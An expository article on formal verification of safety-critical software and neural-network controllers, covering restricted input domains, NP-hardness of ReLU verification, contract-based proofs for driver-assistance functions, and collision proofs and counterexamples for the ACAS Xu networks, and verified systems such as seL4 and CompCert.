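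A smaller domain fixes units before the search begins, as in the example where the sum stayed between 2.5 and 3.5. If no unit's sum is exactly 0 at a given input, a small enough region around that input fixes every unit in the network. Some early verifiers considered only such regions. Katz and colleagues objected that this verifies only an approximation of the property engineers want. A carmaker needs a result for every dry motorway in its domain, and a proof for inputs close to one camera image covers almost none of that domain.

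Verifiers can also restrict the domain temporarily, as a step in a larger proof. For example, to prove that f(x) is at most 1 on [−1, 1], a verifier can split the domain at 0 and prove the bound on each half. This method, called branch-and-bound, keeps the whole domain available for use, but the verifier has to prove the bound on every piece, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. If a designer restricts the domain permanently, the excluded part needs no proof.

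*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) measured how much a verifier gains by shrinking these pieces further. The method cuts away the parts of a piece that are already verified or irrelevant, then tightens the bounds on all the units in the remaining region. This reduced the number of pieces by up to 96%. For one size of network with 800 to 1,600 undecided units, updating the bounds for the smaller region takes 0.3 seconds per piece, whereas recomputing them all from scratch can take 10 seconds. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2025.

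### Hardness in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also reported that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification here means determining whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given forbidden region. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed answer in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for solving one would give a polynomial-time method for all the others in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

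In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in the original proof, though they saw no reason to doubt its conclusion. Katz and colleagues had proposed showing that the problem is in NP by guessing an input and checking it, but they had not shown that a suitable input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve quickly.

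Verification takes only polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, which helps to explain why restricting the domain makes a proof easier. If all but k of a network's units are always active or always inactive across the domain, a verifier has to solve at most 2ᵏ linear problems, however many units the network has. When k is 10, that is 1,024 problems.

However, a small domain does not guarantee a small k. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification remains hard for two-layer networks with a single output on every input domain that contains an open set, meaning a domain with at least a little room in every direction. The paper attributes the difficulty to the ReLU layer rather than the choice of domain.

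This is compatible with the benefits described above because the theorem covers all possible networks. However small a region is, someone could construct a network with many units that switch inside it. A carmaker has only one particular network to verify, and shrinking the domain never increases the number of that network's units that switch inside the domain, and usually reduces that number.

Reducing the number of inputs can help more than narrowing their ranges. Each unit in a network's first layer switches along a flat boundary, and Froese and colleagues use the fact that m such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most about mᵈ regions. With two inputs, 300 units create at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations that 300 independent switches would allow. A single layer of 300 units would therefore be easy to check on a domain that fixes all but two inputs.

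Depth can cancel this advantage. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is still NP-complete for networks whose layers are only four units wide and whose four inputs all lie between 0 and 1. The proof uses networks with many layers.

Even deciding whether a single unit can switch anywhere in a domain is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, according to *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023). Practical tools therefore use quick bounds, which identify many units that cannot switch but may miss others. The worst-case results mean that a small domain does not guarantee easy verification for every network, but they do not predict how long a particular proof will take.

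### Proving the parts separately

Restrictions can also divide one large proof into several small ones. Suppose two parts of a program each have 1,000 possible states, so there are a million combinations to check. If a contract states what each part may assume about the other, engineers can check the parts separately. That takes about 2,000 cases, plus a check that each part satisfies the other's assumptions. These assumptions restrict each part's domain, but they need not restrict the finished product, because the other part guarantees them.

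Urban and Miné describe how aircraft makers combine verification tools. Engineers use Frama-C to prove individual C functions correct, assuming that the program contains no invalid memory references or arithmetic overflows. The CompCert compiler comes with a proof that it translates C correctly into machine code, provided that the program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined. Astrée then analyses the whole program to establish that both assumptions hold. With this division of work, automatic solvers complete 95% of the steps in the Frama-C proofs, and engineers have to help with the rest.

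Nenchev and colleagues used contracts to verify adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's acceleration to keep a safe gap behind the vehicle in front, and lane keeping, which sets the curvature of the car's path. Using their method, CoCoSaFe, they first wrote down the domain and a mathematical model of the car, then divided both between the two functions, and finally checked the program code of each.

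Cruise control and lane keeping affect each other, since speed changes how the car responds to steering and curvature limits the safe speed. The contract lets the cruise control proof assume that the curvature stays within its permitted range, and requires cruise control to keep to the speed limit for bends. The lane keeping proof may then assume that the speed stays within its own range. As a result, the cruise control proof deals with three quantities (the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle in front, and the gap between them), and the lane keeping proof deals with two (the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane).

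For each function, Nenchev and colleagues computed a safe set, a set of states from which some permitted control action can keep the car inside the domain at every later step, even in the worst case the domain allows for the vehicle in front or the road. They then checked whether the controller's code always takes the car from any state in the safe set to a next state that is also in the set. If it does, a car that starts in the set never leaves it, so a proof about a single 0.2 s step covers a drive of any length. Staying in the set is a closed-loop property, meaning that it depends on how the controller and the car act on each other over time.

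The domain was fairly wide in some respects and narrow in others. It covered speeds from 1 to 130 km/h, gaps from 5 to 200 m, and positions up to 2 m from the centre of the lane. The gap also had to be at least the distance the car travels in 0.8 s. The car could brake at up to 4 m/s², but the vehicle in front at no more than 2 m/s², so the domain excluded emergency stops by that vehicle. The coefficient of friction was 0.8, typical of a dry road. Nenchev and colleagues also assumed perfect perception, so the controllers always received complete and accurate information. They fixed the driver's chosen cruising speed at 130 km/h and following time at 1.8 s.

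They tested seven controllers of types already in common use, on an ordinary workstation:

| Controller | Function | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | Cruise | 10 | Counterexample | 3.0 |
| Non-linear | Cruise | 15 | Counterexample | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | Cruise | 5,521 | Proved | 6.1 |
| Neural network | Cruise | 1,672 | Counterexample | 21.4 |
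| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | 8 | Counterexample | 2.5 |
| Non-linear geometric | Lane keeping | 12 | Counterexample | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | Lane keeping | 1,521 | Proved | 7.8 |

These times exclude calculating the safe sets, which engineers have to do only once for each function. The ten cruise-control sets took between 0.2 and 6 minutes each, and the 13 lane-keeping sets took up to about a minute each.

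The two controllers that passed have far more code than the other conventional ones, so a short program is not necessarily the easiest to prove safe. Both are model-predictive, meaning they choose each action by calculating a few steps ahead, and that calculation includes the domain's limits. The two lane-keeping controllers that failed also kept their steering commands within the permitted range, but only the model-predictive controllers accounted for the whole domain. In the cruise-control counterexamples, the vehicle in front brakes as hard as the domain permits while the gap is too short, and the controller does not slow the car enough. The geometric lane-keeping controller passed after Nenchev and colleagues doubled one of its tuning parameters.

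The neural network gives the clearest measurement of how much time decomposition saves. The program checker exceeded its one-hour limit on every safe set, even though the network has only 30 units in its hidden layer. Nenchev and colleagues then checked the surrounding code with a much smaller network substituted for the real one, and checked the real network separately with Marabou, a specialised verifier. Marabou took one minute, and the whole procedure took 21.4 minutes. They did not time a joint proof of cruise control and lane keeping, so the study doesn't measure how much time was saved by separating those two functions.

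### Where a smaller domain does not help

A proof over an empty domain is worthless, and a domain can be empty by accident. Suppose one line of a domain description requires a speed of at least 60, intended as km/h, and another requires at most 40, intended as m/s. No number satisfies both, so a verifier that searches for a state that meets the description but breaks the specification finds none and reports success. The same logic is valid in branch-and-bound, where Zhou and colleagues count a piece as verified if its constraints contradict each other. Engineers can catch the mistake by asking the tool to prove a false claim, such as 0 = 1, over the same domain. If the tool proves it, the domain is empty. Nenchev and colleagues assume in their main theorem that the safe sets are not empty, and they advise revising the contracts or the domain if one is.

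Testing with an absurd claim does not detect a domain that contains only situations the component will never meet. A verifier would accept the impossible case from the take-off example, an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, because that speed and altitude do not logically contradict each other. Engineers can guard against this by checking that situations recorded in real use fall inside the domain.

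The shape of a domain can matter more than its size. Most tools work most easily with a box, in which each variable has its own minimum and maximum. If two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and their sum may not exceed 0.5, the permitted region is a triangle. Zhou and colleagues found that it took much less computation to replace regions like this with the smallest box that contains them, which here lets both inputs range from 0 to 0.5. Half of that box lies outside the triangle, so a verifier may report errors for inputs that the domain excludes. Using the exact triangle avoids this but takes longer.

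Complicated shapes also arise in the CoCoSaFe study. As bends get tighter, the safe set for cruise control shrinks, but its description grows from 79 inequalities to 546, and computing it takes 6 minutes instead of 0.2. For lane keeping, the safe set also shrinks as speed rises, but its description falls from 74 inequalities to 8. A smaller safe set can therefore be easier or harder to handle. Nenchev and colleagues suggest replacing a complicated safe set with a simpler one that fits inside it, which speeds up the proof but excludes some safe states.

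Images cause a different problem because their domain can be tiny in every dimension and still have thousands of dimensions. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives a network 10,000 inputs. Suppose each pixel's brightness, measured from 0 to 1, may change by only 0.01. If a unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight of size 0.1, its sum can change by up to 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. With only five inputs and the same weights, the sum could change by up to 0.005. Splitting the image domain does not solve the problem, since halving every pixel's range once produces 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

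Engineers also have no formula for identifying which combinations of pixels show a dry motorway. They can describe the domain to a person as "a dry motorway", but a verifier needs it as conditions on the network's inputs. Nenchev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming perfect perception, so their controllers received speeds, distances and angles instead of camera images.

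## What has been proved about an aircraft collision-avoidance network on restricted domains?

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks of 300 ReLUs from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Other researchers later tried to prove that a drone following this advice never collides. They failed over the full range of speeds but succeeded over a narrow range for a slightly altered version of the system.

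### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems designed to replace the collision-avoidance equipment on today's aircraft. The version for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu advises the remote pilots of drones to turn. The designers of ACAS Xu worked out its advice beforehand and stored it in a table. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, describes a grid of 120 million combinations of conditions, each with a score for five possible advisories, or 600 million numbers. The tables originally needed hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers cut this to about 2 gigabytes by removing entries where the scores hardly varied, but even that may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that reproduce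 the scores and take up about 5 megabytes.

The system has seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing from the drone, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the seventh is the previous advisory. The system uses these last two to choose one of 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time settings and five previous advisories. The chosen network takes the other five inputs and scores five advisories: a strong turn to the left or right at 3° per second, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5° per second, and "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

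These networks imitate an early version of the table, so a fault in them does not imply a fault in the current ACAS Xu.

### Why open-loop properties do not establish safety

An open-loop property is a claim about a single input and output of a controller, without the physical system it steers. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties. One is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network will advise a turn. A network that output "strong right" for every input would have this property, but the drone would turn at 3° per second, fly a full circle every two minutes, and could turn back into the intruder's path.

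Verifiers can now answer these questions quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 186 of them, covering four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more checked on one network each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 each tool had 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

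None of those 139 proofs shows that the drone avoids a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls such properties "only sanity checks". Collision avoidance is a closed-loop property, because it depends on a long series of advisories and on how both aircraft move from one advisory to the next.

### Searching backwards from a collision

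Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property over the whole range of conditions for which the networks were trained. The drone could fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second (110 to 1,317 km/h) and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, both on any heading. Each encounter began with the aircraft farther apart than the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles). They counted a near mid-air collision as a collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally after losing vertical separation.

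The other assumptions all favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the drone received a new advisory every second and followed it immediately and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Real conditions are much harder, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks, while a proof of safety under them is only a first step.

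The method begins by rounding the state of the two aircraft, including their speeds and headings, before the network receives it. With a grid of 250 feet, for example, every east–west separation between 10,000 and 10,250 feet becomes 10,125 feet. The network can then receive only a limited number of different inputs, which in effect makes it a table again. Bak and Tran could therefore find its advice for any of these inputs by running it, without analysing its weights. This works for a network of any size, provided it has few input variables.

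The search then starts from the collisions and works back in time. It has four steps:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speeds, heading, last advisory and whether the aircraft started at the same altitude.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that region, and keep only the states in which they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
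4. Repeat the second and third steps until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

If no states are left, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If the search reaches the limit of the system's range, it has found a path from the start of an encounter to a collision.

Such a path in the rounded system may not exist in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed each starting position without rounding. If the replay also ended in a collision, it was a counterexample for the original networks. If not, they halved one of the grid sizes and searched again. This process cannot prove that the original system is safe, but they proved that it must eventually end, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original.

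### What happened at different speeds

For the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran began with a coarse grid, which gave 1,267,200 groups of collisions. The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters.

In one of these, the drone flew at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but 58 seconds after the start the aircraft were only 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this by letting the slow drone turn earlier.

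A second encounter is more worrying, because the network caused the collision. The intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 ft/s, and the drone, at 114 ft/s, was already moving clear of its path. Their starting positions and speeds imply that they would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if both had flown straight. The network advised a long right turn that brought the drone back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet.

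Most of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. They left the intruder's speed range unchanged and used a finer grid. This time the search found no path to any of 3.7 million groups of collisions, which proves that the rounded system is safe at these drone speeds. The search took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

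In the next band down, from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was unsafe. Refining the grid revealed a collision in the original system, with the drone at 964.1 ft/s and the intruder at about 1,198 ft/s. The aircraft started at different altitudes, 75 seconds before they would lose vertical separation. When that time ran out, they were 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit. The rounded system was safe in this band when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude.

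Restricting the intruder to low speeds instead, with no new limit on the drone, did not rule out collisions. Bak and Tran still found one, with the intruder flying at 390 ft/s and the drone at 111 ft/s. The likely cause is that the network receives the bearing as an angle between −180° and 180°. When an intruder behind the drone crosses from one side to the other, this number jumps between the two extremes, although the intruder has hardly moved. At that moment the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

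The speed limit helped the proof mainly by making a false claim true, since over the full speed range the drone really could collide. Computing time was not the obstacle. On the finer grid, the full range would have had about 20 million groups of collisions, which would have taken roughly three hours to check at the rate of the successful proof.

### What the proof covers

The proof for 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s applies to the system with rounding. The original networks receive exact distances and angles, and may give different advice at points that rounding makes identical. The proof therefore doesn't show that the original system is safe in this band, although the search found no collision there.

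One remedy is to install the rounding step on the aircraft, so that the aircraft runs the same system the proof covers. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification. They expect rounding to make the advice slightly worse in most cases, but did not measure this for ACAS Xu.

The proof also checks for collisions only once per second and could miss one that happens between checks. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each close at 2,400 ft/s, so one could cross the 1,000-foot-wide circle around the other in 0.42 seconds. Bak and Tran used discrete checks to simplify the presentation, and they point to existing methods for extending the analysis to continuous time. An engineer would need that extension before relying on the result.

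### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also simulated randomly chosen encounters in batches of 1.5 million. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with the altitude difference shrinking. The same-altitude batches averaged 17.07 collisions each, or about one in 88,000 encounters, while the others averaged 0.07.

In the same-altitude collisions, the drone's average speed was 133.4 ft/s and the intruder's was 997.8 ft/s, so the typical failure again involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. (One sentence in the paper has the two the wrong way round.)

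The highest drone speed in any of these simulated collisions was 452 ft/s. An engineer who set a minimum speed from the simulations might therefore have chosen 500 ft/s, thinking it left a margin. But the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 881.6 ft/s and the other collision at 964.1 ft/s. Random tests mostly find common collisions, and a domain for a proof has to exclude the rare ones too.

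Simulation has another weakness if engineers judge a system by comparing the number of collisions with and without it. A system that prevents many more collisions than it causes can score well, even though it sometimes steers a drone into an aircraft that would have missed it.

### Fixing both speeds

Three years before the backward search, Julian and Kochenderfer proved the safety of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system they built as an open example inspired by ACAS Xu. Its 40 networks have half as many units per layer as ACAS Xu's, and the drone's speed is fixed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s.

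They divided the possible encounters into 74.1 million cells and used a verifier to find every advisory a network could give in each cell. They then assumed that the drone might receive any of those advisories at any point in the cell, and worked forwards to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach. This over-approximation includes some impossible encounters, but no encounter in it led to a collision, so the real networks are safe at these speeds. The verifier took 227 hours of processor time.

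Bak and Tran applied their method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds. They had to check only 38,400 groups of collisions and finished in 60.6 seconds. The times are not directly comparable, because 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors could be as much as 2.2 hours of processor time, but that is still about a hundredth of the slower method's 227 hours. Unlike the slower method, however, theirs gives a guarantee about a rounded version of the networks rather than the networks themselves.

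| Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | ACAS Xu with rounding | Original ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Unsafe | Collisions found within a minute |
| 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | Unsafe | Collision found at 964.1 |
| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Proved safe | No proof |
| 200 | 185 | Proved safe | No proof |

The last row shows that slow flight alone does not make the system unsafe, since the rounded system is safe at 200 ft/s when the intruder flies at 185 ft/s. A domain that depended on both speeds might therefore allow some slow flight that a minimum speed excludes. But a drone operator controls only one of the two speeds, and a proof for exactly those speeds does not cover 201 and 185 ft/s.

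The HorizontalCAS proof was also sensitive to its other assumptions. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet when the drone turned at exactly the advised rate and the intruder flew straight. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, they could no longer rule out a collision. They retrained the networks to give warnings more readily, and could then allow a deviation of 0.2° per second. With position errors of up to 5%, the proof failed again. It also failed when the two aircraft had equal speeds, partly because of over-approximation. The domain must therefore limit sensor error and turn-rate deviation as well as speed.

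Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified the original ACAS Xu networks on much smaller domains. They took ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, each on a collision course, and allowed some uncertainty in the starting positions. Their tools proved all ten safe. This result is consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran found, because the ten small regions leave most encounters unchecked. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the ten encounters as a test for verifiers and do not claim complete coverage.

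### A proof without rounding

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that rounding means analysing a substitute for the real system. Their method, VerSAILLE, works on the original network and gives a guarantee with no time limit. It first establishes which actions are safe in each state, without considering any network, and then shows that the network always chooses one of those actions.

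The first part depends on an invariant, a condition that, if true at the start, stays true as long as the controller chooses only permitted actions. Hoare's equation for the division program is an invariant of a loop, and the safe sets of Nenchev and colleagues serve as invariants for a car.

Teuber and colleagues explain the method with a cruise-control example. A car approaches another that drives ahead at constant speed. The controller chooses the rear car's acceleration at regular intervals and must never let it reach the car in front.

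A simplified version with numbers shows how this works. Suppose the car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and the controller decides once per second. If the gap is p metres and the car is closing at v metres per second, full braking removes the closing speed over v²/10 metres. The invariant is therefore

p > v²/10

At a gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, full braking needs 40 m, so the invariant holds with 10 m to spare. After one second of full braking, the gap is 32.5 m and the closing speed is 15 m/s. Full braking now needs 22.5 m, so the margin is still 10 m, and full braking is always a safe choice. If the car keeps its speed instead, after one second the gap is 30 m but the car needs 40 m to slow down. That action breaks the invariant, so the controller must not choose it. Braking at about 2.4 m/s² just preserves the invariant, so the safe actions in this state are all braking rates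 from about 2.4 to 5 m/s².

The network can output any rate in that range, perhaps to save energy or make the ride more comfortable. The second part of the proof has to show that the network outputs a safe action for every gap and closing speed that satisfy the invariant. This is an open-loop property, so a verifier can check it without simulating the car. Combined with the proof about the invariant, it gives a closed-loop guarantee for a trip of any length. Open-loop checks can therefore establish safety if someone derives the right property from the physics, which was not done for the sanity checks on ACAS Xu.

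The physics makes the second part harder because most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and the cruise-control invariant contains v². Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that replaces such conditions with linear approximations, gives the resulting questions to an existing verifier, and checks any counterexamples against the exact formulas. For cruise control, the program took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation, to either complete the proof or list all the counterexamples.

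### Results for vertical avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to networks inspired by ACAS Xa, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the system chooses between the networks according to the previous advisory. The domain covered intruders in level flight within 8,000 feet of the aircraft's altitude, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. They used an existing proof for the safe actions and the invariant. They did not analyse "clear of conflict" advisories.

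| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | 0.28 | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
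| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, a network switched its advice from climbing to descending, which led to a collision six seconds later. For the six unsafe networks, the program mapped every region that contains a counterexample. Engineers could use this map to retrain a network or decide where a simpler controller should take over.

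The proofs cover two of the system's eight networks, but those two cannot be used on their own, because the previous advisory changes during an encounter and a drone or pilot cannot keep it at "do not climb". The proofs also hold only if the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues allowed it to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

These results seem to conflict with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that a similar system, VerticalCAS, was safe against intruders in level flight, but that proof covered smaller networks. Its encounters also began at the edge of the system's range, so earlier advice had already shaped the later stages. VerSAILLE covers every state in the invariant, which may include some that the system's own advice would never have led to. Its counterexamples show that the networks can fail from a recoverable position, but not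 how often an ordinary encounter would reach that position.

### What verifiers can handle now

The ACAS Xu networks are small by current standards. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, also settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But such questions cover only small changes to particular images. One set tested whether small vision transformers, each with under 80,000 parameters, would classify an image the same way if every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of its range. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set and left out questions that were easy to prove or refute. Its tool settled 125 of the 200 questions.

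Proofs that cover all of a system's states are still limited to small networks. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, which they consider the state of the art for this kind of property. The 2025 competition included 12 questions about whether an invariant holds across the entire state space of a simple control task. The tasks had two to six state variables, and the networks had a few thousand parameters. Only α,β-CROWN settled all 12, proving the invariant in six cases and refuting it in the other six.

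Verifiers can also be wrong. One part of the competition consisted of 50 false claims with hidden counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this test too, and its own tool found all 50 counterexamples. Two other tools marked 12 and 18 of the false claims as proved. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof about a network intended for flight should therefore come from more than one tool and account for the arithmetic of the onboard computer.

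### An aircraft that must also fly slowly

The safe band for ACAS Xu, 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, covers less than a fifth of the intended speed range. A drone that can reach 1,000 ft/s would still have no guarantee during takeoff and landing, when it is closest to an airport and its traffic. Many drones would never enter the band. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, ACAS Xu has been demonstrated on NASA's Ikhana, a propeller-driven aircraft whose top speed is far below 1,000 ft/s.

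Even a fast drone would have difficulty staying within the domain, because the proof assumes that its speed is constant throughout an encounter, which can last more than a minute. The proof does not cover a drone that slows from 1,150 to 1,050 ft/s while an intruder approaches, even though both speeds are within the band. A monitor that enforced only the minimum speed would not detect this change.

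Most of the slow flight that the restriction excludes is probably safe, since fewer than one in 80,000 simulated encounters at the same altitude ended in a collision, but no one has yet proved which encounters are safe. Engineers could extend the system's range so that slow drones turn earlier, or correct the jump in the bearing, but either change would produce new networks that need a new proof. They could also use a different component below 1,000 ft/s, but it would need its own proof for slow flight against fast intruders, where the present networks fail most often.

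## Can a general-purpose component be verified too?

A general-purpose component can sometimes be verified. In 2009, a group in Australia proved the core of an operating system correct for every program that anyone might run on it. ACAS Xu, by contrast, has a single purpose, yet researchers could prove it safe only in a narrow band of speeds. Whether generality hinders a proof depends on the kind of generality and on what the proof has to establish.

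### Many uses, many inputs, many programs

A component can be general because it has many uses. A square-root routine works equally well in a video game and in bridge-design software, and it can be proved correct without reference to either.

A component can also be general because it accepts many inputs. Testing every input is then usually impossible, but proof may still be possible. Hoare's division program accepts infinitely many pairs of numbers, and one equation covers them all because the program treats every pair the same way. An ACAS Xu network takes only five numbers as input, but it can treat each small region of inputs differently, so a verifier may have to check the regions one at a time.

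Finally, a component can run or translate programs that other people write, as operating systems and compilers do. How hard it is to verify depends on whether the guarantee covers only the component or also the programs, which can do almost anything. An operating system can stop two programs from overwriting each other's memory without anyone knowing what either program is for. Showing that both programs do what their authors wanted is much harder.

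### A kernel proved for every program

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can bring down everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel with only a few basic mechanisms. It runs threads, keeps their memory apart, passes messages between them, delivers interrupts, and tracks each program's access rights. Device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs.

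In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) compared the seL4 kernel's C code with an abstract specification, which describes what each request to the kernel does but not how the kernel does it. They proved that whenever the C code moves from one state to another, the specification allows a matching move. Any property in Hoare's notation that holds for the specification therefore also holds for the code. The proof also implies that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or mishandles a malformed request, as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

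The proof models a running user program as something that can make arbitrary changes to whatever it has access to. The proof therefore covers "all possible user behaviours, be they benign, buggy, or malicious". It needs no information about any particular program, because the kernel has to act only when a program makes a request or an interrupt occurs.

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines, which excludes the assembly and boot code. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to seL4, and most of the rest went into tools that other projects could reuse. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

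The proof covered a much narrower range of hardware than of programs. It applied to one type of single-core ARM processor, and it assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware all worked correctly. The kernel also runs with interrupts mostly disabled, which leaves fewer points at which an operation can be interrupted. A "general-purpose" kernel can therefore still be a restricted component in the sense used here.

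### Why a small mechanism can serve many uses

Rushby (1984) gave the underlying design principle 25 years earlier in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*. Small, simple and localised mechanisms are easier to get right, and to show to be right, than large or diffuse ones. He proposed a bottom layer that only separates programs and controls the channels between them, with separate parts above it managing files and devices. Engineers could then verify each part in relative isolation. Rushby was writing about computers dedicated to one application and set aside general-purpose systems as more complex, though he expected many of his observations to apply to them too.

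seL4's treatment of memory shows how the principle extends to a general kernel. The kernel does not decide which program deserves more memory. It only checks that a new object fits inside a free region and does not overlap another object, and it leaves the decision to programs outside. Klein and colleagues therefore had to prove that the mechanism works, but not that anyone's allocation policy is sensible. A medical device and an aircraft can have opposite policies and rely on the same proof.

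This arrangement leaves the kernel's users to configure it securely. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, which calls seL4's mechanisms "purposefully general", describes later security proofs. One shows that a program can change only data that the system's access policy lets it modify. Another shows that information flows between programs only where the policy permits, although it excludes secrets that a program could infer from how long an operation takes. Both proofs require a suitable configuration. A running system can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and a mistake in setting them up could break its security.

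The same article reports a test on an autonomous Boeing helicopter. In 2013, professional attackers compromised the original software and could have crashed the aircraft. Engineers then moved its mission software onto seL4 and isolated the camera software from everything else. In 2017, attackers with full control of the camera software could not affect the helicopter's safe operation in flight. The isolation relied on the kernel's proof, which did not show that the flight software could fly the helicopter.

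### A compiler proved for every program in its language

CompCert, the verified C compiler that aircraft makers use alongside Astrée, is general in a similar way. Its proof covers every program that is written in a defined subset of C and avoids undefined operations, such as reading beyond the end of an array. If the source code contains a mistake, the compiled program will contain it too.

Independent researchers tested this claim with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to find compilers that translate them wrongly. The seL4 project quotes their verdict on the page about its own proofs. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had such errors in its middle end, the stage that optimises the program.

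Testing did find errors in CompCert's unverified parts. Csmith had earlier found six wrong-code errors in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not then fully cover. The testers also found that the formal model of one processor's instructions omitted the 16-bit limit on one field, so CompCert could produce a number too large for that field. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error. As on Ariane 5, a real limit was missing from the document that the next stage of work relied on.

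### Why no checker can judge every program

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert do not establish that the programs people run on seL4 or compile with CompCert are correct. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a tool that could decide this automatically for every program. If some programs have a certain property of what programs do and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has that property.

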